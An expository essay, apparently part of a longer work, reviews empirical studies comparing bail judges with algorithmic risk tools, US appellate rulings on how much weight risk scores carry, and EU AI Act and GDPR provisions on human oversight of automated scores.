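| Judge | Defendants released | Arrests after release | Arrest rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 84 | 12% |
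| B | 800 | 104 | 13% |
| C | 900 | 126 | 14% |

The arrest rate rises by one percentage point for every extra 100 people released. The three groups are alike, so if that pattern continues, releasing all 1,000 people in Judge B's group would have led to about 150 arrests, or 15%. Police arrested 104 of the 800 people she did release, so releasing the 200 she jailed would have added about 46 arrests. Her detainees were therefore riskier than the people she released (23% versus 13%), but about 154 of them would not have been arrested.

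The 15% figure is an extrapolation, because nobody in the example released more than 900 people. Such an extrapolation is safer in a court where some judges release almost everyone.

### Simulations that replace the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in their review, used differences in leniency among judges to estimate how a machine-learning model would have done in their place. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The law required judges in the sample to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so they were less likely to be pursuing other aims. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried several assumptions about how much the judges knew beyond what the data recorded.

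In the simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In either case, it could also reduce racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, so the 24.7% figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

The judges did worse than the algorithm mainly on the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest group. The current charge seems to have misled the judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to copy the judges' decisions, reduced crime more than the judges did. This suggests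 that inconsistency contributed to the judges' errors, because such a model reproduces their usual habits without the day-to-day variation.

Rambachan (2024) returned to the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure counts only judges whose mistakes show up even after generous allowance for their preferences, so the others may also predict poorly. Letting a statistical model decide only the kinds of case where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every decision to judges. Letting it decide every case gave mixed results, depending on how much weight one gives to jailing people relative to misconduct.

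In both studies, the model made decisions that no court had requested and no judge could override. The studies therefore compare judges with a hypothetical model, not with the simpler tool that judges use.

### Sixty-two judges and a tool they could overrule

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*), studied bail judges who had an algorithmic risk score and often rejected its recommendations. The detailed figures below come from their 2023 working paper, and the published abstract gives the same main results.

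The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, pretrial staff gave the judge a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so for people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge they faced.

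An override can reflect a different threshold instead of a different forecast. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. Judge B in the example released 800 of 1,000 people, so her rival is a rule that releases the 800 people with the lowest scores. Researchers can estimate the arrest rate for those 800 by repeating the extrapolation with low-scoring defendants only. Let M_J be the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and M_T the rate among the people the tool would have released. The measure of her skill is

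Δ = M_J − M_T

If M_T is 11%, Judge B's Δ is 13% − 11%, or 2 percentage points. She jailed as many people as the tool would have, but her choices led to 16 more arrests. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does, and only uses a different cutoff for jailing them, has a Δ of zero no matter how often she overrides it.

In the mid-Atlantic city, Δ averaged 2.4 points, or about 15% more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They calculate that following the tool without changing the judges' release rates would have prevented about 300 instances of misconduct a year.

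About 69% of the judges also did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. This is the paper's most surprising comparison, but also its least certain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were rearrested. The researchers extrapolate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, so the judges jailed people who were on average safer than the ones they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the true figure could easily be close to 15.9%. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery has a standard error of 14 points, so anything from about 42% to 97% is plausible. The estimate that 90% did worse than the tool is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

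The finding depends heavily on how the researchers dealt with selective labels. Without near-random assignment, they would have had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They calculated that if those guesses could range from none misbehaving to all misbehaving, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

Judges might also look bad because they cared about something the measure left out, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges did worse than the tool. Estimates of a judge's performance from the first half of their cases also predicted those from the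 second half well (a correlation of 0.64), which would not happen if the differences between judges were luck.

### What the better judges respond to

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into two groups. They classed judges as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the tool, and classed the rest as high-skill, so the high-skill group is broader than the best 10%. On average, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

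The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also treated the facts in the score, such as past arrests, in much the same way. Political affiliation and years of experience did not predict skill. Only a past career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed most clearly in how they used information that the tool ignored. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although each fact is only weakly related to risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people with an aggravating factor noted by pretrial staff, such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts do predict misconduct.

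The researchers also built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. High-skill judges did better than the model of their group, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. High-skill judges who departed from their usual patterns were usually acting on something useful (U in the earlier notation), while low-skill judges who did so mostly added ε.

An example of ε is the violent case, noted earlier, that made judges harsher towards unrelated defendants. Low-skill judges' release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate hardly moved. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, which issued the working paper, shows the low point at about 12 points below normal, two shifts after the case. Across all judges, the fall was concentrated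 among non-white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably change, so judges do not seem to have picked out dangerous people for the extra detentions.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances when deciding whether to demand money bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race. In court, the better judges demanded money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment more often.

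A judge who sends addicted defendants to treatment may be lowering their risk rather than predicting it better. If the treatment works, the misconduct rate among defendants she releases can fall below the tool's even if her forecasts are no more accurate. The distinction may not matter to a court that only wants fewer crimes and missed hearings, but it matters to anyone who wants to add the better judges' information to the tool, because knowing that a defendant is addicted would help only if someone also offered the treatment.

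### The Dane County trial

The tool did badly in a different test, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in a working criminal court. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and only in even-numbered cases did the judge at the first hearing receive a printout with the PSA scores, the framework's recommendation and the facts behind them. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go free on a signed promise to return.

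The first analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge made the same choice as the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in 75.5% after seeing it. The 70% often given as the rate at which Dane County judges follow the PSA is therefore how often they agreed with it without seeing its recommendation. In the earlier formula for agreement, *a* is about 0.70, and an agreement rate of 75.5% makes *s* about 0.19. Seeing the recommendation changed roughly one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it, or five to six of every 100 decisions overall.

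Those changes largely cancelled out. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

#### Whether the advice improved decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first can be observed directly, because no one sees how a person required to post cash would have behaved otherwise (the problem of selective labels). Random assignment still makes it possible to measure the change in the second kind of error.

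The two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of these people receive signature bonds in one group, fewer of them must face cash bail there, whatever their total number. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of defendants in the group without the PSA received a signature bond and were not rearrested, compared with 53.1% in the group with it, so needless cash bail fell by an estimated 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and were rearrested fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Chance could easily produce differences this small. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, whether they looked at missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The PSA also didn't make the judge noticeably better at choosing which of its recommendations to reject.

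The same judge saw the PSA in half the cases and decided the other half without it. The judge may have learned how the tool scores people and applied that knowledge in the cases without it, so the trial could understate the tool's effect. The researchers tried to limit this by studying only each person's first arrest during the trial.

#### Whether the PSA alone would have done better

The PSA decided no cases in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out the best and worst results it might have had. Their logic is easiest to follow in the 943 cases without the printout, where the judge and the PSA disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the PSA favoured cash and the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show how the defendant behaved on one. In the other 89, the judge demanded cash and the PSA favoured a signature bond, so nobody knows how the defendant would have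 behaved on one.

Suppose police later arrested 20 of the 195 for a violent offence. Following the PSA would have corrected 20 errors and created 175, because the other 175 people did not need cash bail to keep them from violence. If none of the 89 would have been violent, which is the best case for the PSA, following it would have corrected 89 more errors. Even then, it would have corrected 109 errors and created 175, so the judge was right more often whatever the missing outcomes were.

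If we now count any new arrest, and there were 60 among the 195, following the PSA would correct 60 errors and create 135 in those cases. If the PSA was also right about all of the 89, it would correct 149 errors in total, more than the 135 it created. If it was wrong about all 89, it would correct only 60 and create 224. The data can't settle whether following the PSA would reduce errors overall.

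The real calculation also uses the randomisation to narrow the range, and it gave a similar result. Decisions based on the PSA alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the judge's did. For violent arrests, they would also have included significantly more errors in total. The paper's introduction makes the same claim about missed court dates, but the detailed results mention only violent arrests.

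The violence result is a harsh test of the PSA. A framework may recommend cash bail because a defendant often misses hearings, and that recommendation counts as a mistake if he then commits no violence. The researchers call their results an illustration of the method, since they analysed interim data rather than the full trial.

### Why the tool beat most judges in one place and lost in another

The contrast between the mid-Atlantic city and Dane County looks like a contradiction, but the researchers asked the tools to do different jobs.

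| Study | What stood in for the judge | How strict it was | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | A machine-learning model | As strict as the judges, or more lenient for the same crime rate | Mainly missed court |
| Angelova and colleagues | A points-based tool built for the city | As strict as each judge | Missed court or a new arrest |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | The PSA with a local framework | Cash bail in 36% of cases, against the judge's 25% | Missed court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest, taken separately |

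Strictness probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. In the mid-Atlantic study, the tool had to release exactly as many people as the judge, so it could do better or worse only by choosing different people. In Dane County, the framework set its own threshold for the PSA's recommendations, and about 11 more defendants in every 100 would have faced cash bail under it. Since most defendants behave well, most of those extra demands would have been needless. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the framework's recommendations than against the scores. It does not show whether the PSA would have outperformed the judge if the framework had demanded cash in only 25% of cases. Imai and colleagues similarly concluded that the recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is harmful enough to justify them.

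The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national tool with fixed weights. A sophisticated model is apparently not essential. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points table with a machine-learning model like Kleinberg's, misconduct fell by only a further 0.4 points on average. Fit with the local population may matter more, since the PSA's missed-court scale did poorly in Pennington County.

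The judges also differed in how much they could learn about the defendant. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held over video, lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. A judge who knows so little beyond the report has few chances to find the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. The Dane County judge read a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family from the defence and about the defendant's record from the prosecutor. Neither study varied how much the judge knew, so we can't assume that judges who hold a proper hearing would do as badly as those in the mid-Atlantic city, or that the Dane County judge did well only because of the hearing.

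Angelova and colleagues could also see differences between judges. If they had only averaged over their 62 judges, they would have found that judges do worse than the tool and missed those differences. The Dane County result is such an average, so we can learn little from it about how another judge in another courtroom would compare with the PSA.

### What counts as being right

All of these studies judge a decision by whether the defendant missed court or was arrested, and both are imperfect measures of harm. The police never learn of many crimes, and how often they make arrests for the rest depends on how many officers a place has and where it sends them. A defendant may also miss a hearing for an innocent reason, such as being in custody elsewhere, as the Harris County defendant was. The data in the study by Manchanda and colleagues left out crimes from other counties, so a released defendant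 who robbed someone across the county line would count as a success.

Plain errors are common too. The mid-Atlantic city's records list pretrial misconduct for 1.4% of the people who were in jail at the time, probably because of coding mistakes. In Dane County, the share of defendants recorded as missing court was 29% in Imai and colleagues' paper and 18% in Ben-Michael and colleagues', which used a slightly updated version of the data. Such a large change in a main outcome is a good reason to wait for the complete results.

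Random errors in the outcome data would mostly make the comparison between judge and tool less precise, but unequal policing could bias it in the tool's favor. If a tool has learned where police make more arrests, later arrest records will confirm its forecasts. A judge who discounts a defendant's record because he lives in a heavily policed area may be right about his conduct, yet the study will count her decision as a mistake if police arrest him again.

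Missed court is a useful check because it depends much less on the police, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust it more. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges also did worse than the tool when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court, so unequal policing is unlikely to explain the whole result. But missed court is also a less important measure, since a missed hearing may take up an hour of the court's time and harm nobody.

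### What a rule could take from the evidence

Letting the judge prevail without conditions allows worse decisions, at least where judges decide quickly on paper. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges replaced the tool's choices with worse ones. Judges do have the private information that defenders of discretion cite, but only about one in ten used it well enough to beat the tool, although the others had access to the same reports.

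With present methods, a court could not fairly let only the good judges override the tool, because Angelova and colleagues found their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to be reliable, even with more than three years of cases. A court would have similar trouble using the break-even count for overrides, because it can't check the harsh ones case by case. Rambachan's results suggest that it would be more practical to divide authority by type of case than by judge. A court could give the score more weight where judges as a group make predictable mistakes, such as when a high-risk defendant faces a minor charge, and leave other cases to the judge.

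A rule that lets the recommendation prevail is no safer. In Dane County it would have raised the share of defendants facing cash bail from 25% to 36%, with no good evidence of better decisions. The results from the mid-Atlantic city support deferring only to the tool's ranking of defendants, not to the framework's threshold. Under such a rule, a legislature or court would first decide how much risk justifies detention, and the score would then create a presumption only about who exceeds that level. The presumption would also have to depend on local tests, because a tool that ranks people well in one city may rank them poorly in another.

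None of this evidence covers sentencing. Angelova and colleagues chose bail because the law gives bail judges one aim that researchers can measure. They say the same comparison is difficult at sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. A young offender's later arrest, for instance, would not show whether the judge had misjudged his risk or had knowingly been lenient because of his age.

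## Why courts and legislators have not fixed a rule

The research supports at least a modest rule, such as deferring to a well-tested tool's ranking of defendants, but few lawmakers have written one. In Louisiana, a bad score binds the parole board. New Jersey gives extra weight to some recommendations, but based on the charge, not the score. Elsewhere, courts mostly describe a risk score as one factor among many and let the judge decide how much it counts. Judges have stated some of the reasons in their rulings and scholars have inferred others, but each reason explains part of the pattern and has exceptions.

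### Discretion made the scores lawful

The explanation closest to the courts' own words is that risk scores are acceptable because judges may disagree with them. According to the Harvard comment *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices answered Loomis's objection to group data by saying that judges have the discretion and information to disagree with a score when appropriate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the reasoning in *Malenchik* in similar terms.

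A fixed weight would undermine that reply. Suppose the Wisconsin justices required judges to add a year to the sentence of anyone with a COMPAS score of 8 or more. A defendant who scored 8 could then repeat Loomis's complaint, and the justices could no longer answer that the judge was free to disagree with the score. This explanation is partly an inference, because neither supreme court said it left the weight open for this reason, but it follows closely from what the justices did say.

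The Wisconsin Supreme Court's answer to Loomis rules out only a rule that requires judges to give a score weight. A duty to give reasons doesn't do that, so the justices could have adopted Justice Abrahamson's version of that duty without weakening their answer. They could also have capped the time a score can add to a sentence, at six months for example, because a judge would still be free to give the score no effect.

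In Kansas, a score on the LSI-R, the tool in *Malenchik*, automatically determines whether a person on probation reports to court services or to community corrections. A defendant named Stone, whose appeal Kansas Courts published, objected that the questions were not standardised and that several of her answers had received the wrong points, but the trial judge rejected her complaints. Using the score to decide who would supervise her resembles the uses that the Indiana justices encouraged, and both sides had already agreed on her sentence. Courts may accept a fixed consequence more readily when it does not decide whether someone goes to prison.

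### Appeals that leave the weight alone

Appeal courts could develop a rule case by case, but they usually ask only whether the trial judge abused their discretion. In *State v. C.W.* (2017), the New Jersey Appellate Division explained why it chose that standard for detention rulings. Trial judges would become expert in these cases by hearing so many of them. The statute lists factors that a judge "may" consider, which suggests that the judge has discretion. And if appeal judges reversed every ruling they would have decided differently, they would encourage weak appeals and delay trials that the law is supposed to speed up.

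These are sensible reasons for deference, but they do not require it. The same judges acknowledged that many detention hearings have no witnesses, so the appeal court often reads the same papers as the trial judge. They also noted that most federal appeal courts review detention more independently, under the federal law on which New Jersey largely based its own. A court that reviews the evidence independently must form its own view of any score in the file. It would have more occasion to explain how much weight the score deserves, though it would not have to state a general rule.

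Another possible reason is that appeal courts seldom see cases that require them to decide how much weight a score deserves. Defendants often complain that a judge relied on a score, as Loomis and Malenchik did, and a court can reject that complaint by citing other grounds for the sentence. The Indiana Lawyer's *Possible improper use of risk assessment in sentencing not enough for remand* describes a man who argued that the judge had treated his score as an aggravating factor. The state's Court of Appeals upheld his 99-year sentence for child molesting and incest. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA affirms sex offender's sentence*, the same court found in another case that a trial judge had used a risk assessment improperly, but still upheld the sentence. An appeal court has little need to explain how much weight the score should have had when the mistake does not change the result.

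But some defendants do appeal after a judge rejects their favourable risk scores. *Samsa* and *J.S.* were early examples, and later ones are easy to find.

#### A score the judge called "artificially low"

In *State v. Best* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2023), a jury had convicted Jamal Best, 35, of unlawful sexual conduct with a 15-year-old girl and of violating a protection order. He scored 13 on the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS), which he described as low. The trial judge called the score "artificially low" because Best was a sex offender and the assessment discussed his finances. The judge concluded that Best was likely to reoffend, citing his past convictions, his failure to reform after them and his disruptive behaviour in jail. The judge sentenced him to 54 months, close to the maximum of 60.

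Best argued that the judge had counted a point in his favour against him. The appeal judges did not decide whether he was right. Under Ohio law, they may change a felony sentence only if they clearly and convincingly find that the record does not support certain required findings, or that the sentence is contrary to law. This limits them even more than an abuse-of-discretion standard would. Two years earlier, in *State v. Snider*, the Ohio Court of Appeals had considered and rejected a similar complaint about an ORAS score, which implied that defendants could at least raise the issue. But in a footnote to *Best*, the judges stated that a defendant cannot challenge the weight a trial judge gives to a score.

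The question of whether a general risk tool underrates sex offenders applies to other defendants besides Best. More than a decade earlier, the Indiana trial judge in *J.S.* had discounted a low score for much the same reason. Researchers could test the claim on past cases, and a court or sentencing commission could then give every judge in the state the same answer. But both appeal courts treated the issue as one of how much weight to give the score, so each trial judge can still answer it differently.

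#### A judge who accepted the statistics

The conflict was even clearer in the Iowa Court of Appeals' *State v. Campie* (2025). At 18, Nicholas Campie used Snapchat to solicit sex from a girl aged 12 or younger, and later pleaded guilty to two offences. An expert hired by the defence used statistical risk tools and rated his risk of reoffending as "very low". The judge agreed that Campie was statistically unlikely to reoffend. But because Campie still played down what he had done, the judge thought he might belong to the small group who would, and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

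Iowa law requires judges to consider the risk of reoffending, but the appeal judges held that the trial judge decides how much weight to give statistical evidence, so the expert's estimate was not binding. They also argued that a judge could surely find a higher risk if an offender with a low score promised to commit more crimes, and that Campie's lack of remorse was "just further down the gradient" from such a promise.

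The comparison is reasonable, but they did not say how far down the gradient a fact could still outweigh the statistics. Meehl would have asked how often people with the same low score and the same attitude reoffend. The appeal judges instead cited an earlier Iowa ruling that lack of remorse is highly relevant to risk. The case is weaker evidence about official scores, because a court may be more suspicious of an estimate that one side paid for. Campie's sentence also rested on deterrence and the harm to the victim, so the judge might have chosen prison even if he had fully accepted the estimate.

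In Nevada, Alfredo Gonzalez Puentes complained that a judge had given little consideration to an evaluation showing a lower risk and a report recommending probation. The appellate court affirmed his prison sentence in an order published by FindLaw.

Appeal courts have therefore had chances to say when a judge should follow a favourable score, and have declined. In each of these cases, the judge was harsher than the score suggested. Deference explains the courts' silence better than a shortage of cases does. But deference does not explain why legislatures are silent, since they can decide how much weight a score should carry without waiting for an appeal.

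### No exchange rate between risk and punishment

Courts acknowledge that a sentence has several purposes. Ohio judges, for example, must consider incapacitation, deterrence, rehabilitation and restitution, and must impose the minimum punishment that achieves the law's aims. A rule on how much weight to give a risk score would have to state how much punishment a given level of risk justifies.

The difficulty shows up in even the simplest possible rule. Let d be the number of months that the crime deserves, p the chance of a new offence, and k the number of months that the law adds for risk. The sentence in months would be

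m = d + k × p

If two people commit the same crime, and one has a 30% risk and the other a 50% risk, the second serves four months longer when k is 20 and a year longer when k is 60. A validation study can show whether the two percentages are accurate, but it cannot determine what k should be. A single fact can also affect both parts of the formula in opposite ways. Youth, for example, can raise p and lower d.

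*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats whether to predict at all, which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy as value judgments. It also cites the research on Virginia's judges as evidence that risk scores become harder to use when a sentence has several objectives.

Fixed weights are also rare before trial, where the law largely confines judges to considering flight, danger and obstruction, which suggests that competing aims are not the main obstacle. Kentucky made release the default for low and moderate scores but let judges overrule it. Manchanda and colleagues point out that the legal standard in Harris County sets a burden of persuasion and lists the relevant considerations, but gives magistrates no specific directions for deciding a case. New Jersey's statute requires judges to consider the risk assessment, but its list of factors gives the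 resulting recommendation no more emphasis than the evidence, the defendant's history or the nature of the charge.

Pretrial law lacks a threshold for how much risk justifies detention. A New Jersey prosecutor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. That standard, which the judges in *C.W.* described as "a firm belief or conviction", governs how sure the judge must be but not how high the risk must be. A judge could be completely sure that a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a new offence and still not know whether the law permits detention at that level of risk. Even if a rule required her to accept the tool's estimate, she would have to choose the threshold herself.

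Legislators may not have set a weight for risk scores because they prefer flexible standards in general. On this account, the law treats a risk score like the other factors a judge considers, which it rarely assigns a weight. Green describes how police officers, teachers and social workers, like judges, must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. He cites research that finds "no 'objective' solution" to the balance between rules and discretion.

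### Tools that differ, and one that is secret

Some courts have also doubted the tools themselves. Wisconsin requires warnings about the secret formula and the lack of a local validation study. Ohio appeals judges have called ORAS "a work in progress" that can be at most one factor in a judge's decision. These doubts support the view that no single weight could suit every tool.

A single rule might not suit every part of the same tool. The Harvard comment cites a 2010 study of COMPAS in California, which found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Labels vary even more, so a rule that gave "high risk" the same weight everywhere would treat very different forecasts as equal.

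But a state needs a rule only for the tool its courts use. It could test the tool locally, write the rule in percentages instead of labels, and have an agency update it. Pennsylvania's Commission on Sentencing already chose the cut-offs for its own tool, so a state can do this work.

Secrecy explains less about the lack of a rule than the fame of *Loomis* might suggest. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* criticises the Wisconsin justices for never addressing Loomis's inability to see how much each answer had counted toward his score. That is a good objection to COMPAS, but Manchanda and colleagues state that most criminal justice risk tools are transparent, and they think courts should use only those. Anyone can look up the PSA's points, yet New Jersey still has not said how much a high score should count in a judge's decision.

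Doubts about accuracy can even be a reason to make a rule. Trial judges are poorly placed to work out how much to discount a tool like COMPAS. The Harvard comment adds that people tend to anchor on numbers they have seen, so a judge may unknowingly lengthen a sentence because of a high score. Someone with more time and better data could set one discount for all judges.

### Who benefits from silence

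No court has said that it avoids a rule in order to avoid blame. Scholars infer this motive from the effects of the current arrangement. Green, for example, argues that officials can blame the judge for a faulty tool. Albright's research in Kentucky suggests that judges can also put some of the blame on the score. When no rule fixes the score's weight, a judge can cite the score if it supports the decision and call it one factor among many if it does not.

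A legislature that fixed the weight of the score would lose this protection. Suppose it ordered the release of everyone whose risk was below 30%, and a man with a 25% risk then killed someone. Critics could trace his release to the statute's threshold, whereas under a vague standard they would blame the judge.

The theory fits some existing rules. Louisiana's parole law and New Jersey's gun statute both give a result legal force only when it counts against release. Kentucky's default and Virginia's recommendations favour leniency, and both let the judge refuse. Legislators probably expect more criticism when someone their rule released commits a crime than when their rule keeps someone in custody. Still, four states are a small sample, and legislators who simply favoured longer detention would produce the same pattern. Kentucky's lawmakers also accepted some risk of blame when they recommended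 release without payment for everyone except high-risk defendants.

Courts and legislators may face less demand for a rule than the academic debate suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and a judge who dislikes a tool can ignore it without asking for a change in the law. Defendants with bad scores have more reason to challenge the score than to ask for a rule on its weight, because a rule might make the score count for more.

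### The same gap in European law

The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty of human oversight for AI systems it classes as "high-risk", but it too leaves open how much weight a system's output should carry. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

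Article 14 does not specify when an overseer should reject a score, and an overseer who made the wrong choice about every score would still have the power it requires. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but not the opposite error of rejecting good advice. The American evidence suggests that judges are at least as prone to this second error.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The drafters may have avoided a general test for overrides because Article 14 also covers systems for hiring, education and credit, where mistakes have quite different consequences.

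According to Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, AI may support judges' decisions but must not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". This counts against a rule like Louisiana's, under which the score alone can settle the outcome. It offers no guidance on how much weight a judge who is free to decide should give the score.

Reoffending scores do not fit neatly into the Act's categories. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans some predictions of individual crime, but not tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Such a tool is high-risk under point 6(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration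 of justice and democratic processes* include software that drafts judgments or finds precedents, but no reoffending score. The oversight duty would be the same under either point. As with Brazil's rules, a simple points table may fall outside the Act.

The duty does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date, which is now in Article 113 of the Act.

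#### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has come closer to limiting how much a score can influence a decision, in a case about credit. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes it to lenders. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If the bank's refusal of a loan was the only decision, SCHUFA's score was just a preparatory step and the restriction did not apply to it.

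The CJEU rejected that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' reasoning that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's legal protection.

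The ruling does not govern criminal courts, because the GDPR excludes data that authorities process to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. A separate EU directive covers that data and also restricts solely automated decisions. If judges applied the ruling's reasoning to the directive, a court could not avoid the restriction just by having a judge sign the order. Whether a score counts as assistance, as it is usually described in the United States, would then depend on how judges use it.

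The test would be difficult to apply to judges. The CJEU did not quantify "strongly", and a high rate of agreement would not prove reliance, since the Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the PSA's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it.

The test could also encourage judges to override scores that are right. A court trying to show that its judges did not draw strongly on a score could point to the cases in which they rejected it, and those cases would support its argument even if the score had been right in all of them.
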